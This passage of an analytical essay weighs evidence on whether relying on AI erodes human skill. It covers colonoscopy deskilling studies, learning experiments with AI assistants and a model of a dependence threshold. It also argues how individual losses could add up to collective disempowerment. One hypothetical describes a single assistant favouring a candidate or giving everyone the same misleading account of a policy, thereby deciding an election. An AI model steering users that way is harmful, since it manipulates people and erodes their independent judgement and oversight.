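Oberman also leaves out the loss of skill. In the model, the driver's own route-finding never gets worse, so she would manage well if she stopped listening to the advice, whereas a real driver might be out of practice.

The best-known evidence of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done in the three months after, on days when the centres didn't use it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

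Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, also no higher than before the software arrived.

However, the patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, including those on days with AI. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but other differences may have remained. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy stayed the same.

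*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. The trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

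| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points, so a small loss of skill is possible. The inexperienced doctors may have improved through two years of practice, which could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

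The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using AI. The Polish doctors may have been less attentive on AI-free days without having lost their skill. If so, people who have to go back to working without AI would have less reason to worry, but patients whose doctors switch between the two might still receive worse care on AI-free days.

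### Learning with AI

People who have never learned a skill may be at greater risk than experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library (a set of ready-made tools) that was new to them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors in it and explaining the main ideas.

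The group with AI scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and fixing them alone. They also watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users by six patterns of use. In three of these, people relied on the AI to write or fix their code and averaged between 24% and 39%. In the other three, they asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code, and averaged between 65% and 86%. This doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn.

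Other experiments also suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on how people use it. Liu's *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports trials with 1,222 people. AI helped them with tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension, but they later did worse without it and gave up more often. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The same review describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gains went mainly to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

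*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, points out that someone who uses AI in place of practice can hand in the same work as someone who uses it alongside practice. An employer may therefore be unable to tell them apart, and only a test without AI would show which of them had learned anything.

All these experiments were short. They show that AI can interfere with learning over hours or days, but not that a generation of workers will end up unskilled.

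### A threshold for dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to predict the long-term result. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

a × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − b × H × D

The first part is learning, which happens only on tasks people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more to AI. The constants a and b set the rates of learning and forgetting. People delegate more when AI's ability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them are delegating.

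People who delegate to AI lose skill, which gives them more reason to delegate. Recovery is slow because learning depends on existing skill. If everyone stopped using AI, people with half of full skill would learn about 25 times as fast as people with none.

In simulations, human skill stays above 0.8 as long as K is below 0.8. It then falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.9 and 0.05 when K is 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold, the point where a small improvement in AI causes the largest loss of human skill, at about 0.85. With other plausible settings, the threshold lies between about 0.82 and 0.92.

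They propose that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI, or about one working day a week. The table shows the simulated effect of such rules when K is 0.9.

| Tasks reserved for people | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

In the model, reserving 20% of tasks, or one day a week, leaves people with 92% more skill than they would have with no rule, but still less than a third of full skill. Park and colleagues treat a skill level of 0.5 as the minimum for resilience, and only the 40% rule reaches it.

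The data give the threshold little support. Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, including colonoscopy, to a single measured decline. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits do not test the model. The researchers also treat the Polish result as a loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI, but the doctors had not stopped.

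Park and colleagues mainly test their model on international school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model matches these scores closely. But the test uses internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. Scores may have fallen for other reasons, such as changes to the curriculum. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause and that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model.

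Their scale compares AI and human test scores. On it, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023, and a model from April 2025 reached 0.96. If they are right, skills should already be collapsing wherever people delegate freely. Experiments so far have found smaller and more mixed effects, though a collapse might take years to show. Their model also assumes that people learn nothing from tasks they do with AI, but Contractor and Reyes found that some people learned more with it.

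### Calculators and doctors

People have long relied on tools and experts without anyone calling it disempowerment. Hardly anyone minds that calculators have made long division a rare skill. Sharma and colleagues agree that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. They think the loss matters only if people need the skill to see their situation accurately, judge what they value or act on those values.

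A calculator only works out sums, but a chatbot can also suggest which sums to do, explain what the results mean and advise people on personal decisions, such as whether to end a marriage. Most use of AI may still be closer to using a calculator, since the most common conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample were about software, while the riskiest were about personal matters.

Defenders of AI can add that people who delegate one skill have more time for another. Park and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated people two skills. When AI could do only one of them, people who put the time they saved into the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but when AI could do both, both skills collapsed. These results follow from the model's assumptions, but a general-purpose assistant does leave people fewer skills to move on to than a calculator does.

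Human experts are a closer comparison to AI advisers than calculators are, because experts also advise people on what to do. Sharma and colleagues accept that doctors could disempower patients, since doctors control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health. Medicine addresses this through long ethical training and a duty to respect patients' choices, and patients can ask for a second opinion. Relying on a more knowledgeable adviser can therefore be safe, but partly because of protections that took a long time to develop. An AI adviser might need similar protections, and a second opinion would add little if it came from a copy of the same model.

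### From many people to a whole society

Individual losses are more likely to add up to a collective one if they all favour the same outcome. Suppose 10,000 voters are evenly divided, and 1,000 of them follow someone's recommendation. If they ask 1,000 different friends, the changes will mostly cancel out. If they all ask the same assistant and it favours one candidate, about 500 will switch sides, and that candidate will win by about 5,500 votes to 4,500. Each of the 1,000 has given up only one vote, but the assistant, or whoever controls what it recommends, has decided the election. An assistant that never recommended a candidate could have a similar effect if it gave everyone the same misleading account of a policy.

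A society doesn't need everyone to have every skill. It can manage with few people who know how to run a power station by hand, provided there are enough of them when the software fails. But it could also lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, all able to work without AI, and each year 40 of them retire and 40 recruits replace them. If only 10 of the 40 recruits learn to work without AI, the number of members who can will fall to 400 after 20 years. The results for novices may therefore matter more in the long run than those for experienced doctors.

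Competition could spread the effects of bad advice too. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI systems. If those who let an assistant make their value judgements get more done, they may win contracts and audiences. More and more work would then reflect values that the people producing it don't hold, which could contribute to humans' gradual loss of influence over culture and the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

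Governments could cap assistants' influence or require professionals to practise without them. But Oberman's cap protects people only if the system cannot influence the cap. The officials who set it will probably use AI assistants too, and if they ask those assistants how strict it should be, the cap may no longer be independent of the advice it is meant to limit.
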